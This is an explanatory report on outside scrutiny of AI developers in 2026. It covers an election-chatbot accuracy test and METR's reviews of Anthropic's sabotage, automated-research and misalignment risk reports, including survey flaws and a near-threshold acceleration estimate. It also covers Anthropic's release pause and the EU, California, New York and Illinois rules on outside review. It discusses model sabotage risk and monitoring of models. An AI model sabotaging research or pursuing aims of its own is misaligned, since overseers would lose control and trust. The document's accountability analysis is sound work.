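### A dispute over election answers

Before the American elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 14% of the answers collected in October were wrong or outdated. The share was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%, so the difficulty of the questions alone can't explain Claude's and Copilot's results.

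Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, through which programmers connect Claude to their own software, and that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there. The objection is reasonable in principle, since voters normally use the finished product, which may look up current information or direct people to an official website.

The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results through Claude's ordinary web interface. If so, the missing safeguards explain little of the error rate. The two sides could settle this by asking both versions the same questions on the same day and having people who don't know which version gave which answer check the answers against official information. Even if Anthropic is right about the app, voters may also use chatbots that other companies have built through the developer interface, and those would still have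 the problem.

In its reply to NPR, Microsoft didn't make this argument and said it had improved Copilot's election answers, the only repair either company described. Outsiders can't tell from the statement how much Copilot improved, and a repair made after polling day would have come too late for the people who asked in October. A repeat of the test, like the second face analysis audit, would show whether the change worked.

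### METR's objections to a staff survey

Repeated review of a single company shows more clearly what happens to criticism. Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and issued two versions of its review, one covering the text Anthropic had issued in February and the other covering a revised text that METR expected the company to publish.

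METR's next review, in May 2026, was more critical. It covered the section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research, particularly AI research. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that they could no longer show it was unable to do such research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

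The survey's crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was that this was unlikely, defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 45%, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that the model fell short. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

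The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees could see from its title and opening that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the table containing the crucial question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this a minor problem, but was more sceptical about whether employees could judge the matter, because its own experiments had shown that software developers misjudge how much AI helps them.

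Five of the 16 employees initially gave a more worrying answer than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Following up only the worrying answers can correct those that overstate the risk, but not the answer of an employee who misread the question and mistakenly said "unlikely". METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it had only Anthropic's summaries of the conversations.

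One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. In fact, 15 people had put the chance below 50% and one hadn't answered. METR called this mistake a significant issue with how Anthropic had presented its evidence. One answer out of 16 changes the result very little, but readers of the public report couldn't have discovered it. METR found the mistake because Anthropic had disclosed the follow-up in correspondence, which counts in the company's favour.

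METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence that wasn't in the risk report. This included METR's own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating an important field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the risk report.

Evidence from months of public use can't exist before a launch, so METR's review supports Anthropic's conclusion better than it supports the decision to release the model. The review also arrived late. METR began it on 6 March, sent Anthropic draft objections on 25 March and delivered the finished versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither the risk report nor the review applied to it.

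### What Anthropic changed

METR again wrote two versions of its review. The differences between them show that it expected Anthropic to make clear that one employee hadn't answered the question, and to add the word "modest" to the report's description of the software improvements the survey had asked about. Assuming those changes, METR withdrew its objections to how the company had presented the evidence. It kept its main objections to the reasoning and still judged the evidence inadequate. Improving the survey would have taken longer than rewording the report, because Anthropic would have had to ask the employees again.

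Anthropic made larger changes before its next report. METR had objected that a model could greatly accelerate AI research without automating all of it, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the overall direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research and changes to the rules on redaction and review. A doubling in the pace of AI progress can meet the current threshold even if no model could replace the company's researchers. The report also discusses early indicators of acceleration, a kind of evidence that METR had recommended. Both changes address METR's criticisms, but Anthropic was already monitoring for acceleration before the May review, so METR may not have been the reason for them.

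The terms of METR's reviews changed more slowly. For the May review, Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication, but it did neither. A veto is hard for outsiders to detect, but Anthropic had let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. METR said it wanted later agreements to drop the general veto.

The veto was still in place in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's August argument that its models were unlikely to do serious harm by pursuing aims of their own. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not alter its conclusions. METR based this fairly light review only on the internal version of the risk report, under an agreement that predated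 the embedded project.

Anthropic has also given the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside its management, a way to order a review. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. The trust could have requested a review of the August report, but it hadn't when Mowshowitz assessed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thought it should request one next time. If the trust chose the reviewer, management would have less influence over who examined its work.

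### A threshold just below two

METR's review of 5 November covered the automated research section of the August report. METR had much better access this time because the review was part of its embedded project at Anthropic. It agreed that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

The threshold is hard to apply because two honest people could look at the same data and disagree about whether any of its conditions is met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic's policy compares the pace of progress with what the company would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Progress has to be twice as fast, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the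 trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

Anthropic's public report said AI was accelerating its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less reassuring private version, whose central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

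Since 1.97 is less than two, the public statement was literally true. But a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Outsiders can almost never find this kind of problem, because the public statement contains no error. METR could point it out only because it had read both versions.

METR wasn't certain that Anthropic had reached the wrong conclusion about July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold by then. By November some people thought the answer had become clear. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as writing that, from her reading of METR's other report and Anthropic's policy, the models appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

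Anthropic's position changed quickly that autumn. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires a prospectus describing the risks to investors. It revised the prospectus twice in about two weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic disclosed or did |
|---|---|
| August | Its public risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two |
| 26 October | Its prospectus warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
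| 2 November | The first revision admitted that this had already happened in the past, and that the company might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 judged, with some uncertainty, that this model didn't meet the threshold |
| 10 November | The second revision announced that the company had met the threshold |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models |

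Zinner points out that the statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true. The first was about one model, while the second relied on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disagreed with the first decision, given what METR had reported days earlier.

METR may have persuaded Anthropic to make the change, or Anthropic may have been reaching the same conclusion independently. The announcement came five days after METR's review, but Anthropic had already warned on 2 November that it might soon meet the threshold, and it based its decision on its own forecasts. METR had worked with the company's staff until 29 October, so its questions could have influenced them before it published anything. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his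 own.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public learned of the decision from a document for investors. The decision probably appeared there because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. A vague sentence in a voluntary risk report carries less legal risk.

Anthropic's policy also sets out what the company plans to do at the threshold. It would record all critical work on AI development and use AI to search those records for security threats, including threats from its own staff and models. It also plans deeper tests of whether its models are trustworthy. Its safeguard testing would have to outperform its bug bounties, a goal it had declared complete in October. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

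The pause is the most visible action since then. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that its purpose was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The pause isn't an obvious remedy for the problem METR examined, because the threshold concerns how much AI speeds up research inside the company, and a model can do that whether or not customers can use it. Pausing releases gives the company and its reviewers more time before the public is exposed to a new model, but doesn't by itself slow work on the next one.

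### What the rules require

Everything Anthropic did in response to METR was voluntary. Governments have begun to regulate developers, but most of the rules require them to publish and report information, and few attach any direct consequence to a bad result from an outside reviewer.

Developers who sign the European code of practice commit to more than the American state laws now in force require. For models that might pose large-scale risks, they agree to have qualified independent evaluators run tests in addition to their own. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. Developers choose their own evaluators, so the conflict of interest that distorted the audits in Gujarat remains.

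Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act, which it is based on, is binding. Developers have to report their evaluations to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. If the Commission isn't satisfied, it can evaluate the model itself or choose independent experts to do so. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could lead to a correction even if the developer disagreed with the finding, provided the Commission has enough skilled staff to use them.

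California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside assessors. It doesn't require them to hire any. Developers that do hire assessors choose their own, and must summarise in their public reports how far outsiders were involved. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework, misleads the public about catastrophic risks or fails to report a serious incident on time, normally within 15 days. Discovering a dangerous ability isn't itself a violation, so an outside finding could matter a great deal if it showed that a company had broken a commitment, but it would pose little legal risk to a company that had made few.

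New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline would have mattered in several 2026 cases that companies took months to disclose. But a deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident doesn't help if the company's monitoring misses it, as OpenAI's did in some of the June cases.

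The White House accord of September 2026 deals more directly with outside reviewers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes it as advocating embedded evaluators across the industry. OpenAI chose its own reviewers for the assessments it announced under the accord. A reviewer with a strong reputation can press for more access by complaining in public, as Apollo Research did, but a small contractor would find that harder.

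Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in the same essay for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, as well as limits on how fast companies let AI improve itself. Such a law would mainly affect developers that don't already admit outsiders. It would also help Anthropic, because its competitors would have to meet the same requirements. That is a reason to read his proposal carefully, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong. A developer that asks for binding rules on itself is also giving up some freedom to ignore a bad review.

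Illinois has gone further than the other two states. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the first audits aren't due until 2028. If developers can pick their auditors and replace them after a harsh report, many audits will probably be too lenient. An audit against a company's own safety policy also means less if the company can rewrite the policy. Anthropic's version history (2026) shows that three new versions of its policy took effect in the ten weeks to 8 July.
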